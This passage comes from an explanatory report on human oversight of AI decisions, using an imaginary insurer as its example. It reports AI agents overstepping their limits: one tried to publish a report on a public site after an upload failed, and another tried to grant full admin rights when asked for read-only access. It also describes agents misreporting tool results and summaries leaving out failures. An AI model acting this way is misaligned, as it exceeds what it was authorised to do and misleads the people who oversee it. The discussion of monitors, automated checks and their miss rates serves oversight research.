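The physicians had some reason to trust the citations. In disagreements where one side was right, that side was CORA 84% of the time when a citation seemed to support it (121 of 144) and 67% of the time when none did (50 of 75). But the physicians responded to the citations far more strongly than this difference justified. They changed their answer in 75% of the disagreements with a seemingly supportive citation and 25% of those without one. When they thought a citation supported its answer, they changed their own almost as often when CORA was wrong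 (65%) as when it was right (77%).

A passage can seem to support a wrong answer because it concerns the right disease and drug but lacks the fact that would settle the question. The insurer's letters could fail in the same way. Suppose a refusal quotes the policy's exclusion for gradual leaks, but the customer's pipe burst overnight. An assessor who checks the quotation against the policy will find it accurate. She needs the plumber's report to check whether the exclusion applies to the claim. If the insurer's software marks only the sentences that quote no document, she may not check the sentence with the quotation closely enough.

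The resistance figures come from 25 and 23 decisions. Their 95% confidence intervals run from 79.2% to 100% and from 17.2% to 52.6%, so the gap is unlikely to be chance, but its size is very uncertain. The gap is also only an association, because Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already found the answer persuasive may have been readier to see support for it. Researchers would have to vary the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citation independently to separate their effects, as Chanda and colleagues recommend.

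Other kinds of explanation have not solved the problem either. In Jabbour's experiment, some clinicians also saw which parts of an X-ray had influenced the biased model. They were 63.9% accurate, compared with 61.7% when clinicians saw the predictions without explanations, and the difference was not statistically significant. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

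Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems warn the user when a search found little, and show whether a passage proves the answer or merely covers the same subject. They also suggest requiring an explicit check before anyone changes an answer. They have not tested any of these designs.

### Judging before seeing the model's answer

An assessor who decides a claim before she opens the draft can compare her decision with it. If they differ, she knows the claim needs a closer look. Agreement is stronger evidence that the decision is right than it would be if she had read the draft first. The insurer also needs a record of her first judgement to calculate adoption and resistance on real claims.

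Some experimental evidence supports this order. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which both lay people and physicians deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. Among physicians, the effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first.

However, a randomised trial that compared the two orders directly found no advantage in judging first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American physicians diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4 customised with a long prompt. One group got the model's opinion first, while the other wrote their own answers and then gave them to the model along with the case. In both groups, the model could also compare the two opinions and criticise each.

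The physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85% and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. It also took slightly less time.

These results probably depend on how good the model was. It scored 87% or 90% by itself (the paper gives both figures), compared with 75% for physicians using conventional resources, so physicians who relied on it usually got good advice. The trial had no planted errors, so it provides little evidence about how well physicians resist a model's mistakes. Still, after the judge-first group consulted the model, their scores on diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 of 146 cases.

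The trial also exposed a weakness in using a model as the second reader. As noted earlier, the model listed all of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. Everett and colleagues report that the prompt told the model to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's answer, but the model already had that answer, and the transcripts suggested that it had not followed this instruction.

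A small test by Roy and colleagues suggests the same. They gave AI agents a medical image and a yes-or-no question, then a false finding. The strongest model abandoned a correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when the finding came as a sentence attributed to a radiologist, compared with 1 of 13 when it came from a software tool. The models' written reasons almost never mentioned the conflict. The two versions differed in more than the named source, so the test doesn't prove that the model was deferring to the radiologist. Even so, an insurer that uses a model to check its assessors should make the software withhold the assessor's decision until the model has answered, because telling the model to ignore the decision is not enough.

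Judging first doesn't fully protect the person from the system's errors either. Every physician in the CORA experiment had recorded an answer before seeing the system's, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted.

For the insurer, the extra work depends on the decision. An assessor who reviews a refusal should read the file anyway, so it takes her perhaps half a minute to write "pay in full, sudden burst, plumber's report on page 30" before she opens the draft. But if she normally uses the model's letter as a guide to the file, she loses that help.

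### Making reviewers stop and think

Interface designers have tried to stop people from accepting an AI's suggestions too quickly, using a technique called cognitive forcing. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three versions on 199 people recruited online. The participants had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

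Together, these designs reduced but did not eliminate reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation straight away. They worked better for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so an insurer can expect its staff to complain about such a feature and look for ways round it.

Amoei and colleagues cite a trial by Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues (2014) as evidence that cognitive forcing does not reduce diagnostic error, but the trial tested a different kind of forcing from Buçinca's. Sherbino's team taught medical students strategies for noticing and correcting biases in their own diagnoses. The students had to remember to apply these strategies, while Buçinca's software imposed a pause that participants could not avoid. Sherbino's trial also did not involve AI, and diagnosing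 a patient is much harder than choosing a substitute for rice. The two results give more reason to change the screen than to add more training on bias, but neither study tested experts who were checking an AI.

In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi's team tested the effect of adding cues to the screen. 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, three of whose recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light with a numerical rating for each recommendation. The rating was the average of judgements by three models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not.

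This is the most direct evidence that a deployer can improve experts' use of flawed advice. However, the trial is a preprint, and the confidence interval for the improvement runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The researchers tested both cues together, so they can't tell which one helped. Planting the errors may also have made the traffic light look better than it would in use. Three other models have a fair chance of spotting an error that a researcher inserted, but they may share a mistake that ChatGPT makes on its own. The models in Sánchez's study tended to share mistakes in this way. The light would be green for a shared mistake, which would give the physician even less reason to check the advice.

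Amoei and colleagues recommend drawing reviewers' attention to more specific warning signs, such as unsupported citations, answers that change when the same model runs again, answers that accept an unsafe assumption in the question, and rare or unusual cases. The insurer could run the model three times on each refused claim and warn the assessor if any run produces an approval. It would need to test that warning too, because a model can make the same mistake in all three runs.

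### Experts who resisted

Outside the laboratory, some professionals have dealt with faulty tools quite well. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a score that estimates the risk to the child to help them decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to calculate some scores from incorrect inputs. The researchers later worked out the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

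Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They did not know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could judge the risk without relying on the score. This observational study shows that people can override a score for reasons other than stubbornness, but it doesn't show that staff caught every serious error.

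Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina (2022) studied radiologists in three departments of a large American hospital. The departments used AI tools to look for breast cancer and lung cancer, and to estimate the age of children's bones. In all three, the tools' results often differed from the radiologists' first judgements and came with no explanation, which made the radiologists less certain. The lung specialists questioned the results by looking at the images again and trying to relate the tool's findings to what they knew, and they regularly used those findings in their final judgements. The radiologists in the other two departments did not do this and mostly disregarded the tools' results.

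Ignoring a tool protects a patient from its errors but also loses any help it could have given. The study did not measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the lung specialists' patients got better diagnoses. It does show that questioning an opaque tool takes time, and that buying the tool for people qualified to question it may not be enough to ensure that they do.

Evidence from routine care is mixed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and some patients received drugs they did not need. The clinicians still did much better than the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment.

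In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, researchers checked whether physicians had simply copied a chatbot's text. A classifier trained to distinguish the notes of physicians with and without the chatbot's help did little better than chance, so the physicians evidently did not copy the text wholesale. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show whether the physicians would have noticed any.

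The hotline staff and the lung specialists both had information that did not come from the tool, and both could make the decision without it. An assessor has the same advantages if she can open the claim file, has time to read it and still decides some claims from scratch. (A later section covers how skills decline over time.)

### When a person and a model beat the better of the two

An expert who catches some of the model's errors may introduce others, so the insurer needs to compare three error rates on the same claims: the assessor's alone, the model's alone, and the assessor's when she uses the model. Vendors like to report that people do better with their product than without it, which is a much lower standard than doing better than the model alone.

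In a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Everett and colleagues designed their workflows in response to these results. Their physicians improved more, but still did no better than the model.

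Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) carried out the largest review of such comparisons, combining 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. The combination tended to beat both when the person alone was better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI alone was better.

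A likely reason is that people who are better at the task are also better at spotting the AI's errors. When the model is better than the expert, the expert will often miss its errors, and overrides may do more harm than good. Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of the studies on the subject found "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate, and that highly trained experts show it most strongly. Physicians' rejection of 61 correct answers from CORA fits this pattern.

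Vaccaro and colleagues also found that humans and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone on decisions, such as classifying an image. They did relatively better on creating content, such as text, but few of the experiments covered this, and the gain over the better of the two could be chance. The insurer's letter involves both kinds of task, so the assessor may well improve the wording of a refusal while making the decision behind it worse.

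Reviews of medical AI reach similar conclusions, with less certainty. Peng Liu and colleagues analysed 52 clinical studies and found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, according to the abstract in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (2025). But Medical Economics reports that clinicians working with AI did not outperform the AI alone. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found only ten peer-reviewed studies of language models that met their criteria. Two measured diagnostic accuracy, and their combined result was compatible with anything from a 92% fall to a 33-fold increase. Two others used broader scores for diagnosis and treatment, which were 4.88 percentage points higher with AI, but the effect in a new setting could plausibly range from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41.

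The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a large trial in which a generative AI tool improved clinicians' decisions but made no significant difference to patients' health in the short term.

A lower error rate for the model is not enough reason for the insurer to remove the assessor. The error rate counts a £50 underpayment and a wrongly refused claim for a burnt-down house as one error each, and the assessor may be much better at preventing the second kind. The law may also require a person. But where the model does better alone, the insurer should give its assessors a narrower task than approving or rejecting every draft on general impression. It could send them only the claims on which they outperform the model, as in learning to defer, or have them check one thing that the model often gets wrong,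 such as documents missing from its summary.

### Design choices, from stronger to weaker evidence

Whichever design it chooses, the insurer should first find out how many errors its own assessors catch. The test suggested earlier, with known errors mixed into ordinary work, could use 50 drafts containing mistakes the model really made. If assessors caught 40, the catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. That is precise enough to show whether review works at all, though not to compare two similar designs. The insurer should also count how many correct drafts the assessors wrongly changed. (Approving an AI agent's actions while it works raises further problems, which the next section covers.)

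1. **Don't show assessors drafts that are likely to be wrong.** Several controlled experiments found that wrong advice reduces professionals' accuracy, and Jabbour's showed that it can be worse than no advice. If the model does badly on subsidence claims, assessors should decide those claims without a draft. No trial has tested this policy itself, but the harm it avoids is the best-established finding in this field.
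2. **Warn assessors about particular drafts, using a check that is separate from the model.** One randomised trial with physicians supports this. The insurer should test the warning on the model's natural errors and see what assessors do when it wrongly stays green.
3. **Have assessors record a decision before they see the draft.** Buçinca's experiment and the Columbia study suggest that this reduces deference, but Everett and colleagues found no gain in accuracy. It makes most sense for refusals, where a wrong decision does the most harm and the assessor has to read the file anyway.
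4. **Give assessors the whole file, time to use it and the power to override.** The evidence comes from field studies at the hotline and the hospital, which cannot prove cause and effect. In the EU, deployers of high-risk systems will have to provide competence, authority and support in any case.
5. **Show whether a cited passage proves the decision.** The CORA experiment gives a good reason to try this, but only from a small association, and nobody has tested the remedy. The insurer could ask assessors to name the fact in the file that brings the claim within the quoted exclusion.
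6. **Don't rely on general training or highlighted explanations alone.** The physicians in Qazi's first trial had 20 hours of training and still did much worse with flawed advice. Sherbino's teaching did not reduce students' errors, and the explanations in Jabbour's experiment made no significant difference.

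## Supervising AI agents that act in many steps

The experts in those experiments judged one recommendation at a time, and nothing happened until they had decided, whereas an AI agent takes actions as it works through a task. Suppose the imaginary insurer lets an agent handle a whole burst-pipe claim. It reads the file, writes to the plumber for a report, books a contractor to dry the house, calculates the payment, transfers the money, writes to the customer and closes the claim. That might take 40 actions, and an assessor who checked each one would save little time.

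An early mistake can also spread. If the agent wrongly records the leak as gradual in its third action, every later action may rely on that error, and the final letter will look well supported. Mitchell and colleagues describe another error, called tool hallucination. A tool is any software the agent can operate, such as a payment system. The agent may invent a tool, use a real one with the wrong settings, or misreport the result. For example, the assessor could read "contractor booked for Tuesday" when the booking had failed.

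Some actions can't be undone by the time a reviewer sees them. An insurer can discard a draft refusal, but it can't unsend an email that contains another customer's medical details. Testing before launch can't rule out such mistakes, because an agent can combine actions in ways that nobody listed. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people have to supervise agents while they run.

The person supervising an agent is often the one who wants the task finished. An assessor with 12 claims to close before lunch has a reason to approve whatever the agent proposes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that whoever oversees an agent not benefit from the approval. The insurer could ask a colleague whose targets don't depend on the claim to review large payments, though the colleague would first have to learn about the claim.

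### How many requests one reviewer can handle

Here is a hypothetical example. An insurer runs 50 agents, each taking 20 actions an hour, and its rules send 10% of actions to a person for approval:

50 × 20 × 0.10 = 100 requests an hour

If a proper check takes three minutes, the requests need 300 minutes of work every hour, which would take up all the time of five full-time reviewers. If breaks, meetings and difficult cases take up a quarter of their day, the insurer needs seven. Requests also arrive unevenly, so some will wait even with seven reviewers.

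If only one reviewer is available, she can keep up by spending 36 seconds on each request, which is barely enough time to open a claim file. If she takes three minutes instead, she handles 20 requests an hour while 80 more join the queue. After eight hours, 640 requests are waiting, which would take her another 32 hours to review. Meanwhile, the agents sit idle, or the claims team starts to question the need for her approval.

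At three minutes a request, one reviewer can support ten of these agents. For her to support all 50, the insurer would have to cut the share of actions it escalates from 10% to 2%. An organisation should do this calculation before it buys the agents, because their number can grow much faster than its staff. Wu and colleagues argue that the gains from an agent lose their value if checking its work uses up the time it saved.

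### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows repeated requests to approve an AI's actions. Mitchell and colleagues attribute it to the mental demands of reviewing as well as the number of requests. To judge a request properly, the reviewer has to remember the agent's goal, its plan and what it has already done, while new information arrives faster than she can read it. Because most decisions are routine, she gets into the habit of judging quickly, and people don't easily switch to slow, careful thinking in the middle of a task.

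The best usage data come from Anthropic, which develops Claude Code, an agent that writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Many users also stop the requests from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking. About 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

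Most commands are harmless, and even a careful reviewer would approve them, so high approval rates don't prove inattention. To find out whether people notice the dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

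Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a separate automated check blocks risky actions, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six of the 116 that auto mode let through, so using both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the test conditions may have made people look worse than they are. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no project of their own to lose, whereas an assessor who pays the wrong person has to answer for it. The testers were also approving computer commands, not decisions about insurance claims. But their lack of personal stake does not readily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because it was the same early and late. The fall fits Mitchell and colleagues' account, although the testers who reached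 50 requests may have differed from the others.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest enforced breaks, shorter shifts, and moving people between supervised and unassisted work. They also suggest planting known errors among the agent's requests, as the insurer could do with draft letters, and giving people a break or retraining when they miss one. These remedies draw on research into human attention, but Mitchell and colleagues did not test them on people who supervise agents.

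### Where to put the check

Instead of asking about every tenth action, the insurer can choose what kind of thing its assessors approve. On the burst-pipe claim, the main options work like this:

| What the expert reviews | What she can judge | What goes unseen |
|---|---|---|
| The plan, before the agent starts | Whether the steps make sense, such as getting the plumber's report before deciding | What the report turns out to say, and what the agent does if a step fails |
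| Each irreversible action | Whether this payment or letter is right, if she can open the file | Earlier steps that shaped the action, and anything the rules wrongly treat as reversible |
| The details of an action, which she can edit | Whether the payee, amount and policy clause are correct | Steps the agent skipped, and facts that do not appear among the details |
| The finished work | Whether the results fit together and match the file | Failed attempts along the way, and harm that has already happened |

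People seem to engage with plans. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan is short and arrives before work has started, so it is easy to change. Users probably reject many plans because they prefer another approach, so the 39% does not measure how well people spot danger.

A good plan can also falsely reassure a reviewer, because the agent may depart from it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. In an incident at Anthropic, an agent tried and failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt. A reviewer would have had no reason to object to a plan to upload the report to the drive. The insurer could limit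 this risk by approving only the listed steps and requiring a new request for any others.

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions greatly reduces the workload. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model classified almost a million actions by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the 50 hypothetical agents would produce eight requests an hour, so one reviewer could spend seven minutes on each.

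The insurer should expect a higher share, because nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering, and agents that handle claims send more letters and payments. Someone also has to decide what counts as irreversible. Anyone can change "gradual" back to "sudden" in a claim record, so that entry would not need approval. But an assessor who approves the refusal an hour later will see "gradual" in the record and may believe it. The approval request should therefore link to the plumber's report as well as the agent's notes.

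Some systems let the expert correct an action instead of only accepting or refusing it. In 2025, Amazon described both options in Bedrock Agents, its service for building agents. With user confirmation, the agent proposes an action and the user answers yes or no. The other option, return of control, passes the details of the action to the customer's own software, which can show them to an expert, accept her changes, carry out the action and then tell the agent what happened. For example, an assessor could change a payment from £2,400 to £1,900, and the insurer's payment system would send the corrected amount.

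Reviewers need to see exactly what an agent plans to do, because it may respond to a reasonable request with an unreasonable action. In another incident at Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. A reviewer would probably have approved a description that said only "set up billing access", but could have replaced the role if the description had named it. Editing works best for actions that a few fields can describe, such as payments. But as with any suggested answer, the assessor may accept £2,400 because it is already on the screen. For large payments, the insurer could hide the suggested amount until she has entered her own.

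Reviewing finished work interrupts the agent least. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent complete a logical unit of work and then showing all its changes together, which makes it easier to see whether they fit together. This is safe only if the changes have no outside effect until someone accepts them. The insurer could let the agent edit a copy of the claim record, but not handle real money. The reviewer also needs a log of what the agent did, because the agent's summary may leave out failures. Software can compare the summary with the log before she sees either.

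### Review under pressure at a software company

Programmers have long reviewed finished work in this way. They submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can examine before it is merged into the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to these reviews at one software company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

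The company reached the goal in the tenth month, when monthly pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times the early-2025 baseline among the 564 developers with at least three active months. Not all of that increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month and estimated a gain of 1.46 times at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026.

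Total volume rose 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The reviews changed as follows:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
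| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. The changes had also become larger. With more changes to review, and larger ones, reviewers probably read each one less closely than before. Silent approval isn't necessarily careless, though, because a reviewer may read a sound change and have nothing to add.

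He and colleagues found no obvious sign that this had made the company's code worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the automated reviews made up for the lost human ones, or the human ones had not been catching much. They conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop, since their measures miss many defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. An insurer would have the same difficulty if it judged its agents by the number of reopened claims, because few customers appeal when their claims are wrongly refused.

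This was one company with an unusually strong push towards AI, and wider data are less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations. People reviewed a smaller share of pull requests with traces of AI use than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it.

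Reviewing only at the end also means that nobody can correct an agent partway. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, among tasks its researchers' agents completed successfully over the previous six months, more than half of those that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This figure comes from an automated classifier and excludes tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It also doesn't show how many of those tasks would have failed without help, since a researcher may step in just to change what she asked for. But OpenAI says that agents still need significant human steering, especially on complex tasks.

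By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Even if its researchers had done nothing but supervise, they would have had about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. An organisation that plans only for approvals and a final review will therefore underestimate how much expert time supervision takes.

### The case for fewer checks

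Anthropic argues that a rule requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. It says the important thing is that people can intervene when they need to. Anthropic sells these agents and benefits when customers let them run longer, but Mitchell and colleagues, who are far more worried about agents, also want to save people's attention for decisions that need human judgement.

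The arithmetic can favour fewer checks even when they let some dangerous actions through unseen. Suppose the insurer replaces many requests with a smaller selection. The selection will catch more dangerous actions if:

(share of dangerous actions in the selection) × (catch rate with few requests) > (catch rate with many requests)

Testers caught 17% of dangerous actions early in a session and 5% after 50 requests. At those rates, a selection would need to include only about 30% of the dangerous actions to beat the 5% rate, because 0.30 × 0.17 = 5.1%. A reviewer who receives 100 requests an hour reaches her fiftieth after half an hour. With eight an hour, she would take more than six hours, and she would have time to open the file. These rates come from one artificial experiment, and 17% would still be a terrible result for an insurer. The formula is more useful than the numbers, because the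 insurer can apply it to its own catch rates, which it can measure by planting errors.

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The comparison also leaves out every session that the safety systems missed.

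As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving actions to watching the agent. In Anthropic's earlier study, people new to Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets the higher rate as a sign of active monitoring. That is probably part of the explanation, since 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections. But 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and experienced users may also interrupt more because they give it harder tasks.

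Supervision by watching also tends to weaken on complicated work. Among customers' agents, Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Someone who sees only eight requests a day may have lost track of what the agent is doing by the time one arrives. The operators Bainbridge described had the same problem when they had to take over a plant they had only been watching.

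Reducing human checks is safer in software than in most other fields, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. Automated checks don't solve this problem. Auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and Anthropic says it does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. The insurer could reasonably stop asking assessors to approve file searches and transfers between teams, but still require an assessor to open the file before any refusal goes out.

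## Writing expert judgement into prompts and workflow rules

An assessor who keeps correcting the same mistake can write the correction once, as an instruction that applies to every later claim. The imaginary insurer can't retrain its vendor's model, so prompt controls are its main way to change what the model drafts. But the model may not follow the instruction, and if it does, that may introduce errors into letters that used to be right.

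### From an assessor's knowledge to an approved version

Experts first state the standard and its exceptions, preferably with real cases. For example, an insurer could write, "We pay for a pipe that burst overnight, however old it was, unless the customer ignored a warning," and include old claims that illustrate both the rule and the exception. This gives a model specific guidance, whereas "Treat customers fairly" gives it little to work with.

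In *PolicyPad*, Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025) observed 19 workshops in which nine mental-health specialists helped OpenAI draft rules for its models. The specialists wanted to test each rule immediately on realistic conversations, so the researchers built an editor in which a group drafts rules together while each member privately tests how a model behaves under them. In trials, 22 specialists in mental health and law wrote more novel rules with the editor than with a baseline, including more specific guidance on when a model should defer to a human expert. This doesn't show that the rules improved the model's answers, but an insurer can copy the method with a shared document and a test account.

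Engineers then choose a form for each statement. If software can check it, they write a hard rule in ordinary code. If the exact wording matters, they write a template that the model can't alter. Only statements that require reading and judgement need to be instructions to the model.

| What the expert says | Form | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody pays out more than £5,000 alone" | The payment system demands an assessor's login | An agent splits the payment in two |
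| "Every refusal must quote the exclusion" | Software compares the quotation with the policy and holds the letter if they differ | The quotation is accurate but the exclusion doesn't apply |
| "Always tell customers how to appeal" | A fixed paragraph | The appeal address changes |
| "Don't call a leak gradual without evidence" | An instruction to the model | The model ignores or misreads it |

Next, experts judge the new version's output on a fixed set of old claims whose right answers they have already agreed on. They shouldn't know which version wrote which letter. The set needs ordinary claims as well as the kind that prompted the change. The team should also keep some claims back for a final test, because otherwise it will adjust the wording to suit the claims it has seen.

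Having another model do the judging is risky. *CompliBench* (2026) found that model judges were too strict with replies that complied with the rules, for instance marking down paraphrases that the rule allowed, and too lenient with replies that broke them. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that when a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, model judges tended to rate replies that followed the user higher. On one set of such examples, most did significantly worse than random guessing. A model judge might therefore rate higher the letter that gives an insistent customer what the policy excludes.

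Finally, a named owner approves the version and records its exact text, the model it ran on, the test results and the reason for each change. The owner should be someone who decides claims, because an engineer can confirm that an instruction does what its author intended but may not notice that the intention was wrong.

### A correction that breaks other cases

Suppose an assessor keeps rejecting refusals in which the model has treated a burst pipe as a gradual leak, which the policy excludes. Her note says, "Not gradual. No plumber's report says so." An engineer turns this into an instruction never to apply the exclusion unless a plumber's report says the leak was gradual. The team then tests it on 200 old claims. These invented figures show how many the model decides correctly:

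| Type of claim | Number | Original instructions | With the correction | After a revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst pipes | 20 | 11 | 19 | 18 |
| Gradual leaks with a plumber's report | 20 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Gradual leaks shown only by photographs or the customer's account | 20 | 17 | 8 | 16 |
| Roof leaks | 20 | 19 | 15 | 19 |
| All others | 120 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Total | 200 | 175 | 170 | 181 |

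If the team had tested only burst pipes, it would have reported an improvement from 55% to 95%. Across the whole set, the correction fixed eight answers but introduced 13 new errors. The model now approves claims for gradual leaks that no plumber inspected, and requires a plumber's report for leaking roofs.

The assessor was right about the claims she had seen. She would also have accepted dated photographs as evidence, but she had no reason to mention them. The revised instruction asks for some evidence that water escaped over weeks and lists what counts as evidence. It gets one fewer burst-pipe claim right than the correction did, but does better overall.

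Even so, the team should be cautious about the revision. If it fixed seven claims and broke one, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The claims the team held back would be a better test.

Real models show similar side effects. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) describe a case in which GPT-5-mini was given eight instructions for one reply. It followed the instruction to write in JSON, a strict data format, and so could not follow four others, such as an instruction to use only lower-case letters. No error message appeared. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports that adding a list of banned words to the system prompt made its handwritten test cases significantly harder for models.

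### How reliably models follow instructions

Anand and Chattaraj put up to 20 simple instructions about format, length and content in one prompt. Three commercial models followed a single instruction about 96% of the time, but when there were 20, they followed only 60%, 43% and 20% of them. The test was harsh because the researchers drew the instructions at random from a pool of 22, and the longest prompts nearly always included some that no reply could satisfy together. But about 12% of the instruction pairs that a reply could satisfy also failed together significantly more often than their separate results predicted.

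In *Prompt Design at Scale*, which has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at once. Once there were 80 rules, no reply followed all of them. The models may still have followed most of the rules. If a model followed each of 80 rules 95% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would follow all 80 in only about 2% of replies. An insurer with 80 rules in its prompt should therefore decide which ones matter most and check those separately.

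The order of instructions also matters. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models on pairs of contradictory instructions. Among replies that followed one of the two, 72% to 95% followed the first when both were in one message, compared with 23% to 63% when they were in separate messages. A keyword check found that at most 2.9% of replies flagged or hedged the conflict, so the insurer probably wouldn't learn from its letters that two of its instructions disagree.

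The best position for a rule in a list depends on the model. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found that most models complied better with rules near the start, but Claude and Gemini models complied better with those near the end.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change a model's answer. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models the same table of genetic data and two very similar requests for a ranked list of 20 genes. With some models, each request produced much the same list every time, but the two requests produced lists with very few genes in common. The requests differed slightly in emphasis, which may explain some of the gap. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of research on language models in psychology, cites a study in which trivial changes, such as new labels for the answer options, could make models change their answers more than 70% of the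 time. So even if an insurer runs the same prompt ten times and gets the same decision each time, the decision could still change if a colleague reworded the prompt.

McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations on user requests for things the operator had forbidden. On average, the models followed the operator's rule 84.6% of the time. They should break such rules less often in ordinary claims, because most claimants don't try to get the model to ignore its instructions.

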